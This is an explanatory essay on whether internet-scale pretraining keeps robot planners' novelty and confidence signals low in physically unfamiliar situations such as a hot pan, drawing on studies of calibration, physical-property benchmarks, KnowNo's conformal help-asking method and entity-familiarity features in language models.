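# How internet-scale pretraining affects whether robot planners notice physically unfamiliar situations

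## The argument and the terms it uses

A robot planner is the component that chooses a robot's next step from an instruction and a view of the scene. Many planners now run on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data, mostly text and images from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. Suppose a household robot with such a planner is told to clear a stove with a frying pan on the back ring. The planner identifies the pan at once, selects the sink as the place for it and sends the gripper towards the handle. The robot has never touched a hot pan, so it has no experience of what hot metal does to a rubber fingertip or to the plastic bowl in the sink. A person in a strange kitchen might first hold a hand near the pan to check for heat. The robot will stop, look again or ask only if some number in its software passes a threshold.

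One argument is that this number will usually stay low because of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses internet text and images. The training data include so many descriptions and photographs of pans that a pan is about as familiar as an input can be. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, come close to this view when they argue that nobody has verified that knowing what objects are is enough for deciding how to act on them. But they are writing about how researchers explain robots' success, and it takes further premises to conclude that the number will stay low and give no warning.

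### Two designs for the planner

In one common design, the planner is a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The planner calls ready-made skills, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and separate controllers carry them out. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes two early examples. SayCan combines a language model's score for how relevant a skill is to the instruction with a learned estimate of whether the skill is feasible in the current state. Code as Policies has the model write a program that calls perception and control functions. In this design, the planner's knowledge comes almost entirely from the internet, and any robot data is used in the skills. SayCan is a partial exception because its feasibility estimate makes the choice of skill depend partly on what the robot can do.

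The other design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a vision-language model that developers fine-tune (train further on a smaller, more specific dataset) to output robot movements. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Its developers wrote each robot action as a string of eight whole numbers: one to end the task, three for a change of position, three for a change of angle and one for how far the gripper opens. They trained existing vision-language models on a mixture of web data and demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. The model learned about meaning from the web data, so the robot could pick out a rock as an improvised hammer. It learned movements from the demonstrations, and Brohan and colleagues state that its physical skills stayed within the range that the robot data covered. None of the eight numbers stands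 for force or temperature, and the model's input was a camera image and a written task, so a robot trained this way could lift hot pans without directly recording their heat.

Current systems often combine the two. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a vision-language model that breaks a task into steps and calls a vision-language-action model as a tool. If the task is to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model can look up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instruct the action model to pack the rain jacket. The action model turns that instruction into movements of a few seconds each. Its training data combines recordings from three types of robot with public text, images and video.

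Some robots now also work without the trained action model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, describes systems in which a general-purpose model sends movement targets straight to the robot's low-level controller. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat trained policies on many robotics benchmarks without task-specific fine-tuning. Such robots rely even more on general pretraining, so the worry about a silent signal applies especially to them. But the reported results are also a reason to doubt that a model needs a robot's experience of a task to perform it.

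### Signals, and what they measure

A novelty signal is any number that a system computes at run time and that should rise when the situation is unlike what the system knows. Three kinds matter here. The first is based on the planner's confidence in its own answer. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Firoozi, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method that uses this confidence to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. The second is the distance between a new input's embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an image or a text internally, and a stored collection of embeddings. The third is the disagreement among several models, called an ensemble, that receive the same input. Engineers treat this disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

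All three are attempts to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, contrast it with the uncertainty that comes from noisy sensors or from chance in the world. A few dozen careful squeezes would help a robot learn how hard to squeeze a wine glass, but they would not reduce the uncertainty caused by a grainy camera.

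A planner is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are correct. Calibration is measured over a whole set of inputs, so it can hide failures concentrated in one kind of task. Suppose a planner states 95% confidence on each of a thousand household tasks and gets 950 right. It is perfectly calibrated over that set even if all fifty failures involve hot objects. Its confidence gave no warning of those failures, because it was the same for every task. Calibration is also generally hard to preserve when conditions change, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*.

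Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher number than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A score of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than chance. The score depends on the two sets of inputs as well as the detector, so a detector with an AUROC of 98% at telling kitchenware from farm animals may still be unable to tell pans the robot has lifted from pans it has not.

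### Novel compared with what?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) means unlike a stated reference set of data, but authors often don't state the set, and Sinha and colleagues observe that robotics has no agreed definition of the term. The two sets that matter here are the internet corpus on which the foundation model trained and the robot's own interaction data, which records the movements, forces and outcomes when the robot acts on objects. A situation is physically unfamiliar if it lies outside the interaction data, whether or not the robot can recognise the object. The hot pan is ordinary in the internet corpus but entirely new relative to the interaction data, so calling it "novel" is neither true nor false until the reference set is specified.

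The two sets differ in published results. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that cleared an umbrella, a toy duck and a bottle of yogurt from a table, although none of the three appeared in the model's manipulation data. The developers present this as handling novel objects. The objects were new relative to the manipulation data, but toy ducks are common on the internet. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers usually define out-of-distribution against robot demonstrations, so an object that counts as new may have appeared many times in the model's pretraining data. The Qwen-VLA robot did handle physically unfamiliar objects on its first attempt, but none of them requires a very precise grip.

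Work on image recognition has run into the same difficulty. The pretraining data of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, covers so much that "unlike the training data" is no longer a useful criterion. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) therefore defines an out-of-distribution image as one that belongs to none of the categories on a list the user writes. A robot's owner could write such a list too, but a list of object names would still put the hot pan and the cold one under the same entry.

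That problem has little to do with pretraining. Sinha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cases. In the first, the inputs change but the right response to each input does not, as when a drone trained on daytime images flies at night. In the second, the right response to the same input changes, for instance because an unobserved feature is different. An ordinary camera cannot observe a pan's temperature, so unless a glowing ring or steam reveals the heat, the hot pan and the cold pan produce the same image. No signal that depends on the image alone can then separate them, however the model was trained. Some failures that look like effects of internet data will therefore turn out to be caused by a missing sensor.

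### The argument in five steps

Each step below comes with the kind of finding that would refute it.

1. *Internet data describes nearly every household object.* Common household things that web text and images barely cover would count against this. Single objects are probably the wrong place to look for them, and combinations a better one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) grants that internet-scale pretraining brings previously unseen scenarios into the training distribution, but holds that it cannot cover them all, because the number of cases grows exponentially. Its example is a child running into the street in a snowstorm while a self-driving car faces a broken traffic light.

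2. *The robot computes its novelty signal from a model trained on that data.* This is a matter of engineering, and it fails for any robot whose signal comes from a force sensor or from a model trained only on its own logs. It is also less secure for vision-language-action models than for planners that call skills, since fine-tuning on robot data can overwrite part of what pretraining put there.

3. *Such signals fall as familiarity with the internet data rises.* The test is to vary the pretraining, hold everything else fixed and watch the signal on physically unfamiliar objects. If it stays as high, or separates handled from unhandled objects better than before, the step is false. An overconfident robot is not enough to establish it, because ordinary classification networks are also often confidently wrong on inputs unlike their training data.

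4. *Description does not supply physical experience.* A model with no interaction data that chose grip forces, or judged when a handle was too hot to hold, as well as a model with plenty of such data would refute this.

5. *So the signal stays low where experience is missing.* Someone could test this directly, by recording the signal on a real robot for objects it has handled and objects it has not, all of them easy to recognise. A signal that rose reliably for the unhandled ones would sink the conclusion, whatever became of the steps before it.

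The claim that description is no substitute for experience has the most developed theory behind it. Chen and colleagues split what a robot needs into a semantic part, z_sem (what the objects are, how they are arranged, what the goal is), and a physical part, z_phys (mass, friction, the geometry of contact and the like). Writing π for the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action a, they say current vision-language-action models rest on the assumption that

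π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem),

or in words, that once the robot has the meaning of the scene, the physical details make little difference to what it should do. They reject this because static images and captions never include the result of pushing, lifting or squeezing anything, and they conclude that no amount of such data could fill the gap. That is reasoning from the form of the data, without an experiment, and "no amount" is strong. People write down a great deal about what happened when they picked things up. The narrower point is hard to dispute: two objects can look identical and behave differently in the hand, and a caption that fits both cannot tell a robot which one it is holding.

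The five steps also have a gap, because the first four give a reason to expect a low signal but do not rule out something else raising it. Internet text contains many warnings about hot pans. A planner that has learned from them may split its confidence between "pick up the pan" and "check whether the pan is hot", in which case pretraining would raise the signal. Anyone defending the conclusion has to show that this seldom happens, or that it happens only for hazards people write about.

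### Three test cases

In the hot pan case, the object is obvious and the danger is well documented, but the heat doesn't show on camera. Two other cases challenge different parts of the argument.

An unlabelled bottle of cleaning chemical is easy to recognise as a bottle, but its contents cannot be identified by sight. The internet has plenty of advice about which cleaning products must never be mixed, but a planner can use it only if it has some idea of what is in the bottle. Handling experience is not much help either, because a robot that had lifted a thousand such bottles would grip them well without knowing any more about their contents. A novelty signal based on the robot's own record could therefore stay low because the bottle is physically familiar, even though the chemical inside is a serious hazard.

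Text covers most of what a robot needs to know about handling a thin drinking glass, and any language model can state that glass is brittle and should be held gently. But that doesn't specify how much force a particular gripper should apply to a particular glass, which may be wet from the sink. Mehta and colleagues point out that objects which seem closely related can need different grasps and different patterns of force, so experience with mugs may not be enough to determine the right grip. Hardware makers are working on sensing. Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that the hands of 1X's NEO home robot have tactile sensing and force control, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can take on everyday chores. Even a robot that can measure its grip force needs a way to determine how much force is too much.

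## What internet text and images leave out about handling objects

Internet datasets are far larger than robot datasets, which can make them seem to cover nearly every household object. LAION-2B, a public dataset, contains about two billion web images paired with text. *PhyDEX* (2026), a dataset for testing whether robot models can judge the weight and balance of objects they throw, contains 35,357 episodes from simulated kitchens, so LAION-2B has more than 50,000 captioned images for each episode. PhyDEX covers only one skill, and collections that pool recordings from many laboratories, such as Open X-Embodiment, are larger. But every real recording takes up a robot's time, while people caption their photographs without developers asking them to.

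The ratio depends on the unit. The PhyDEX recordings last 143.2 hours at ten time steps a second, or about five million steps, so counting steps reduces the ratio to roughly 400 to one. The two collections differ more in content than in size. A captioned photograph of a pan records how the pan looks and what someone called it, while a PhyDEX episode records a movement and how the object responded. A model trained on two billion captioned photographs will probably recognise the pan, but whether that training also prepares it to pick the pan up depends on which facts the task requires.

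### Three kinds of physical fact

A type fact is a physical fact about a whole type of thing, for example that bleach is corrosive or that glass is brittle. A state fact is about one object at one moment, for example that this pan is hot or that this bottle holds acid. A contact fact is about what happens between one robot and one object, such as how hard this gripper may squeeze this glass. The three test cases require all three kinds of fact.

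| Case | Type fact | State fact | Contact fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frying pan | Hot metal melts many plastics | This pan has just come off the heat | How long these rubber fingertips can hold it before they soften |
| Unlabelled bottle | Some cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed | This bottle holds acid | How hard this gripper can squeeze before liquid spurts out |
| Drinking glass | Thin glass breaks easily | This glass is wet and has a small crack | The range of force between dropping it and breaking it |

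Text can supply facts about a type of object, often in more detail than a robot needs. It cannot supply facts about the current state of a particular object unless someone has recorded them, as on a bottle's label, or tells the robot. A camera shows some of these facts, such as a crack or a film of water, but not the heat of a dull black pan or the contents of an opaque bottle.

Neither text nor images can provide the contact facts in the last column. Text can give a first guess, because reference tables list typical friction values for rubber on glass, but when the glass actually slips depends on how worn the fingertips are, how wet the glass is and where the gripper holds it.

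The remedies also differ. A robot can use a thermometer to check whether the pan is hot, even if it has never lifted a pan. Practice would help with the glass, and so could pretraining on robots' interaction data. The claim that description does not supply physical experience is therefore too broad, because it is wrong for many type facts and closest to the truth for contact facts.

### What people don't bother to write

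Even facts that hold for a whole type of thing can be missing from a very large corpus, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. For example, the phrase "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", so a model trained on such text may rank murder as more common than breathing.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, examined whether image captions also leave out the obvious. They explain such omissions by the ordinary rules of conversation, under which people say what is informative and skip the rest. Someone captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball will not add that the ball is going to fall, because that is too obvious to mention, but a model could have learned from that detail what happens next.

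Researchers searched several training corpora for keywords that signal position, number, negation or order in time. They then checked 100 hits of each kind by hand to see whether the words described something visible in the picture. In LAION-2B, 0.3% of captions contained a position phrase, but some of those were expressions like "right of way". About 0.1% of captions gave a real spatial relation. By comparison, 3.2% contained the word "black".

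A tenth of a percent of two billion captions is still about two million, which could be enough to learn from, so Kamath and colleagues also tested the models. One test showed two household objects and asked whether the first was on, under, left of or right of the second. Across the four skills, open-source models scored on average 54 percentage points below people. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. When the researchers told annotators to include the missing information, the annotators did, and models fine-tuned on those captions improved.

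None of the four skills involves touch, heat or force, so applying the result to handling is an inference. It is a reasonable one because photographs can't make up for missing text about weight or temperature as they can for colour. In the study, "green banana" is a more likely phrase than "yellow banana", presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow, but vision-language models still handle colours well because images show them.

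Reporting bias may lead text to overrepresent hazards instead of leaving them out. People warn each other about hot pans but say nothing about cool ones. A planner trained on such text could know a lot about burns but misjudge how often a pan on a stove is hot. This is a guess, because Kamath and colleagues did not count warnings. Given this possibility, though, we cannot conclude from reporting bias alone that a planner will overlook the danger.

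### Ratings of touch and movement

Psychologists have collected large sets of human ratings of words on many dimensions, such as how exciting the word is, how much one experiences the thing by touch or smell, and how much one uses the hands or torso with it. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini and compared their answers with people's for about 4,442 words.

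People don't agree perfectly with each other about such ratings, so the researchers used the level of agreement between people as the standard. A model failed on a dimension if its ratings matched individual people's significantly less well than people's ratings matched each other's. The models passed 16 of 28 comparisons on seven dimensions with no direct link to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 on six sensory dimensions, and 2 of 20 on five motor dimensions. GPT-4 achieved all six of the sensory and motor passes.

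This is some of the best evidence that text conveys bodily experience less well than other parts of meaning, but it is evidence about words. A rating measures how strongly people connect "flower" with touch, not how tightly to hold a stem, so a model's performance on the ratings may not predict whether it chooses a sensible grip.

The models are also several generations old. Those trained on images as well as text came closer to human ratings than the text-only models did, both on visual dimensions and on touch, so pictures seem to carry some information about how things feel. However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than image training.

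### Judging an object from a photograph

A robot planner has to judge the object in front of it, which a word rating doesn't test. *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhysObjects, a dataset for measuring how well a model judges objects from pictures. The paper's models are now out of date, but few later studies give such a useful breakdown by property.

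The dataset covers eight main properties of household objects. Five are mass, fragility, deformability, material and transparency, and the other three describe containers: what they contain, whether they can carry liquid and whether they are sealed. The researchers left out friction because it can be hard to estimate without interaction. They generated 417,000 labels automatically from object categories and collected another 39,600 from crowd workers for cases where the category name was unlikely to determine the label.

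Nobody can say how fragile a vase is on a scale of ten, so for mass, fragility and deformability the workers compared two objects at a time. To get comparable answers from the model, InstructBLIP, the researchers asked it a yes-or-no question about each object and turned the two probabilities into a score. For object o and property c,

s(o, c) = p(yes | o, c) / p(no | o, c),

and the probability that object 1 has more of the property than object 2 is

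P(o₁ > o₂ | c) = s(o₁, c) / (s(o₁, c) + s(o₂, c)).

If the model gives "yes, fragile" a probability of 0.8 for a wine glass and 0.5 for a mug, and gives "no" the remaining probability, the scores are 4 and 1. The formula then gives an 80% chance that the glass is more fragile. This only ranks the objects and doesn't provide forces in newtons or masses in grams.

On the crowd-sourced test questions, the untuned model averaged 66.2%, against 55.6% for always giving the commonest answer. A language model that never saw the pictures did better than either, with 72.6%. It had only the name of the object's category and a few worked examples from the dataset. The examples gave it an advantage, so the comparison isn't quite fair to InstructBLIP, but the pattern in its scores is informative:

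| Property | Text only | Untuned InstructBLIP | Fine-tuned InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it carry liquid? | 92.2% | 59.4% | 87.5% |
| Mass | 73.3% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Fragility | 64.9% | 78.4% | 94.6% |
| What is inside it? | 50.9% | 35.1% | 83.3% |
| Average of all eight | 72.6% | 66.2% | 87.5% |

The text-only model did best on whether a container can carry liquid, which can largely be inferred from the type of object, such as a mug. It did worst on what was inside, which depends on the object's current state and can hardly be inferred from knowing that it is a mug. Camera images do help with contents, as the fine-tuned score shows, but "contents" here meant contents that a person could clearly see and identify, so the unlabelled bottle would have been recorded as "unknown".

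Fine-tuning raised the average to 87.5%, and the model already gained substantially from a tenth of the data. The crowd workers labeled the objects by looking at the same photographs, without touching anything. Much of the untuned model's weakness was therefore a failure to use what can be inferred from a picture and general knowledge, and it could be fixed without more physical experience. A low score on a physical test doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks a robot's experience.

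Gao and colleagues then had a GPT-4 planner query the vision-language model before writing a plan. Over 51 tasks, the share of correct plans was 33.3% without a vision-language model, 56.9% with the untuned one and 88.2% with the fine-tuned one. On a real robot arm, fine-tuning raised success from four tasks in ten to nine in ten. But the researchers made sure every movement worked, so the trials measured only whether the plan was right. One instruction was to put the three heaviest objects to the side, which a planner can follow without knowing whether the arm can lift them. The researchers acknowledge that the model could not determine whether the arm can lift an object, because its outputs do not correspond to real physical quantities.

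They also report an error that a robot would have had no reason to suspect from the model's confidence. Asked whether a glass jar was translucent, the fine-tuned model wrongly gave "yes" a likelihood of 0.91. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but the error involved a very familiar object.

### Rising scores on physics tests

PhysBench, a benchmark from 2025, has 9,802 questions about the properties, arrangement and movement of objects in images and videos. GPT-5 had the top score, 64.4%, as of February 2026 in Wizwand's *Physical Perception on PhysBench*, a ranking of published results. The ranking leaves out newer models such as GPT-5.5, so it probably understates what the best models can do now.

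Small differences on this benchmark mean little, since the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores 52.9% in *PhysEvolve* (2026) and 48.5% in the *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). Comparisons within one paper are safer. In *PhysEvolve*, accuracy on questions about motion rose from 54.7% with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 83.5% with the 32-billion version, but accuracy on questions about throwing rose only from 46.1% to 47.1%.

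PhysEvolve then trained the smaller model on questions built from a physics simulator, which showed how changing something in a scene changed the outcome. The model's throwing score rose to 54.9%, well above the larger model's, while its overall score barely changed. This training on consequences, which required no robot, taught the model something that extra size had not.

A model can also answer questions on such a test correctly without relying on what it is shown. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVista*, criticise PhysBench because the wording of its questions lets models answer some of them without watching the video. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, asked for numerical answers instead, using more than 3,300 pairs of video and text. They found that models relied more on knowledge memorised in pretraining than on the video and text they were given. This is worrying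 for robots, because a model that assumes a bottle will behave as bottles usually do will be right most of the time but wrong about a bottle filled with sand.

Newer models still show a similar imbalance. *TriPhysBench* (2026) separates questions that depend on physical knowledge from questions that depend on measurements, and five of the six models did better on the knowledge questions. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the best model overall, averaged only about 50% and scored 17.4 points higher on the knowledge questions than on the measurement ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but we would expect a gap in this direction if pretraining supplies facts about types of objects more readily than facts about the state of a particular object.

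### What video can add

Video can show the result of a push or a squeeze. Chen and colleagues argued that internet data never includes such results, but they were discussing still images and captions. A clip of someone lifting a full bucket shows the arm straighten and the body lean, and the soundtrack may include the sound of water sloshing. Video is the best starting point for arguing that the internet can teach handling, and recent progress supports that argument.

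In *Asking the World*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on CLEVRER, a set of videos of rigid objects colliding. The questions ask what caused an event, what will happen next and what would have happened if one thing had been different. GPT-4o (2024) answered 27.29% correctly and GPT-5.5 (2026) answered 67.24%. Random guessing gets about 11%, because a question counts as correct only if the model judges every option correctly.

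The same GPT-5.5 correctly answered only 26 (43.33%) of the questions about 60 real videos of billiards, bouncing balls and toy cars. With so few questions, the figure is rough. It may also understate the model's ability, because the model received eight still frames from each clip instead of the full video. Even so, the score is much lower than on the simulated scenes.

Zeng and colleagues got much further by giving a model a physics simulator. Their system, built on Gemini-3-Flash, reconstructs the scene, adjusts the hidden physical values until the simulated motion matches the video, and then runs experiments in the simulation. With no task-specific training and no robot, it scored 80.82% on CLEVRER (Gemini-3-Flash alone scored 34.32%) and 71.67% on the real videos. So a model without any handling experience can work out some of an object's hidden properties, as long as it can watch the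 object move.

The *OmniFysics-Nano-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that estimates each object's mass, density, friction and bounciness from a single picture taken by a camera on a robot's wrist. It passes these estimates to a simulator where the robot's control policy can practise. When a recording of a real interaction is available, the system compares the simulated motion with it and corrects the estimates. The report calls such property values "prior-informed estimates rather than measurements". For a thin glass standing on a shelf, the first estimate of friction would be based mostly on glasses in general. The system can correct that estimate only after something has pushed or lifted the glass, so a robot that does the lifting has to choose how hard to squeeze before the correction.

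The robot could manage without the right value if it recognised that it didn't have it. Some questions in Peng and colleagues' benchmark test whether a model recognises that a quantity such as friction cannot be read from a video, and others test whether it recognises that the outcome of a scene is open. Physics tests rarely include such questions, which are very relevant to a robot that ought to stop and check. But the right answer to the questions about open outcomes is always "indeterminate", so a model could score perfectly on them just by preferring that option, without judging what the video did not show.

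## Why a planner's confidence in its answer can stay high

A robot that cannot tell how hot a pan is could still act safely if its confidence fell whenever a missing fact mattered. KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help, is a good case for checking whether this happens, because every step of its calculation is published.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which uses a language model that receives the scene only as text. An object detector lists the things in view, and the model's input is that list, the user's instruction and a few example plans from other scenes.

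1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The software labels the options A to E, asks the model which one is right and reads off the probability of each letter.
3. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a fixed threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses one or stops the robot.

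The multiple-choice format scores single letters instead of whole sentences, so the length of an answer doesn't affect its score. The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so "take the pan" and "take the black pan from the back ring" would get different scores even if they led to the same movement.

The threshold comes from 400 calibration scenarios in which people have marked the right option. Each scenario i has an input text xᵢ and a right option yᵢ, and its score is

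κᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ)_yᵢ,

where f(xᵢ)_yᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. The user picks an acceptable failure rate ε, and the software computes

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ / N empirical quantile of κ₁, …, κ_N,

where N is the number of scenarios. For a new scene x, the options that survive are

C(x) = { y : f(x)_y ≥ 1 − q̂ }.

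With 400 scenarios and a failure rate of 15%, q̂ is the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Conformal prediction, the statistical theory behind the method, guarantees that the right option will be among the remaining options at least 85% of the time, provided new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes. Ren and colleagues adjust ε slightly so that the guarantee also holds, with 99% probability, for the particular 400 scenarios they drew.

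KnowNo's guarantee doesn't require a well-calibrated model. When KnowNo used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, instead of its usual model, PaLM-2L, it still reached the target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A lower threshold can therefore make up for overconfidence, though the robot then asks more questions. But KnowNo applies the same threshold to every scene, so it can single out the scenes that call for a question only if the model's probabilities differ there.

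In one test, a real robot in an office kitchen received deliberately ambiguous instructions. It asked for help in 67% of trials, and its plan was correct in 87% of all trials, compared with 62% when it never asked. A planner built on internet text can therefore signal uncertainty, at least when the doubt is about what the user meant.

### A hot pan and two bowls

Suppose someone tells the robot "bring me the pan" and there is one pan in view. With invented probabilities and an invented threshold of 0.10 (so q̂ = 0.90), the calculation might look like this:

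| Option | Invented probability | Reaches 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Pick up the frying pan and bring it | 0.96 | Yes |
| B. Pick up the kettle and bring it | 0.015 | No |
| C. Pick up the chopping board and bring it | 0.01 | No |
| D. Open the drawer | 0.005 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.01 | No |

Only A remains, so the robot picks up the pan without asking. The calculation used the text x and the constant q̂, neither of which includes the pan's temperature. If the object detector reports "frying pan" whether the pan is hot or cold, then x_hot = x_cold, and C(x_hot) = C(x_cold) = {A}. The 0.96 is a reasonable score for which object the user wants, but the procedure does not check whether that object is safe to hold.

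Adding hot pans to the calibration scenarios would not solve this. Suppose 40 of the 400 scenarios contain a hot pan, the right answer in each is E, and the model gives E a probability of 0.01, so each of the 40 has a score of 0.99. Because q̂ is the 341st smallest score, up to 59 scores can exceed it, and KnowNo can meet its 85% target while getting every hot pan wrong. With 80 such scenarios, q̂ would rise to at least 0.99 and the threshold would fall to 0.01 or below. The robot would then ask about every cold pan as well as the hot ones.

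Ren and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the text fully describes the objects in the environment and the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. The kitchen trials give some idea of how often the second assumption fails, since the plan was right in 87% of trials but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The option probabilities don't reflect failures that happen after the robot has chosen the right step.

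In KnowNo's own safety example, the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", and a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. Both bowls fit the instruction, so the model spreads its probability over two options, both remain, and the robot asks which bowl the person means. The question also gives the person a chance to keep metal out of the microwave, but the model is uncertain because there are two bowls. If the metal bowl were alone on the counter, the robot would ask only if the model's knowledge about metal and microwaves moved enough probability to another option, such as E. That could happen because the input includes the word "metal", whereas the description of the hot pan contains no comparable word.

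Even if the detector reported that the ring under the pan was glowing, the planner might still respond to the instruction in the usual way. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an association that was frequent in pretraining can outweigh a condition stated in the prompt. One of the two failures the model predicts concerns the choice of actions. The paper's test questions include everyday situations where an obvious action conflicts with a stated condition. Picking up a pan when someone asks for it is an obvious action of this kind.

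Splitting the confidence into parts doesn't help with the pan either. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) calculate separate scores for perception and for the decision. The perception score is a lower bound on the probability that the model has identified the objects in an image correctly, and the decision score estimates the probability that the written plan obeys a set of formal rules. When the perception score is too low, the robot looks at the scene again. A clearly visible pan would get a good perception score however hot it was. A rule against gripping hot things wouldn't solve this, because the software starts its check from the objects that the model found in the image, and "pan" does not include "hot". This is a deduction from their definitions, not a measured result, as they tested the method on ground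 robots and in a driving simulator.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

The pan example shows that a planner can be confident for a good reason and still miss the danger. It may also be confident for a worse reason. Language models have internal signals for whether they recognise a name, and these signals affect whether they answer a question or decline it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate, often interpretable features. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. One feature was active almost only for known names, and another almost only for unknown ones. For example,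 "Michael Jordan" activated the known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature.

The researchers then changed the features to test whether this changed the model's behaviour. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. The model refused nearly every question when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and refusals fell sharply when they removed that feature from the model's weights. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer to a question it had previously declined, about an invented player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

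Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the model before it had any chat training, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model learns the recognition signal during pretraining and learns to use it during later training.

This matters because a model can recognize something without knowing much about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested the gap between recognition and knowledge in four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The main test used 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A measure of how concentrated the model's internal activity was, taken before it began its answer, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of about 95% to 98%. This worked about as well in the smallest model as in the largest.

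Under a strict standard, however, the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the other three about 2, 10 and 19. Under a more lenient standard, the counts ranged from 6 to 33. A typical error was to identify the athlete correctly but add a title the athlete never won. The familiarity measure was a poor predictor of which famous athletes the model would get wrong. In the largest model it scored 68%, no better than a simple measure of uncertainty about the first word of the answer. The best result was 93%, for a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Brzezinka treats even that as only suggestive, because these comparisons rest on just 42 names, sometimes with fewer than ten in one of the groups.

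Across 2,520 responses about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, the models refused to answer twice and hedged once.

The test proposed earlier for the claim that signals fall as familiarity rises was to vary the pretraining and hold the rest fixed. A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), comes close to this. It compared two general-purpose models with versions that had the same architecture, size and vocabulary but had continued pretraining on Polish text. With the extra pretraining, the correlation between a model's familiarity score for a Polish name and the number of views of the name's Wikipedia page rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one pair and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. This fits the idea that common things come to register as familiar, but it doesn't show that confidence rose for all names, because a score that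 tracks popularity better should also be lower for rare ones.

The same study directly changed the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of its twelve models that refused questions without intervention. Lowering the signal increased refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and raising it reduced refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero.

Familiarity can also pull a model towards a specific wrong answer. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* gives an example in which the prompt describes the entrepreneur Elon Ganor. The description activates associations with the much more famous Elon Musk, and the model gives "Elon Musk" a far higher probability than "Elon Ganor". KnowNo uses this sort of probability, which is high here because the wrong name is familiar.

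All of these experiments used names, so applying their results to objects in front of a robot is an inference. It has some support, because KnowNo gives the planner object names as text, so "frying pan" passes through the same kind of model. But a frying pan lacks the kind of facts a model can recall about a person, such as a birthplace or career, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that the self-knowledge they found may be specific to recalling facts. None of these studies looked for a feature that distinguishes things the model has read about from things a robot has handled, and a language model trained without handling data has had no training signal to develop one.

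### When the doubt exists but doesn't affect the answer

The Polish models' internal activity contained more information about familiarity than their output did. Uncertainty about the first word of the answer separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 68% to 83%, far below the internal measure. A method like KnowNo, which uses output probabilities, would miss the difference, but a detector that uses internal activity might catch it. The embedding detectors in the next section are a version of that idea.

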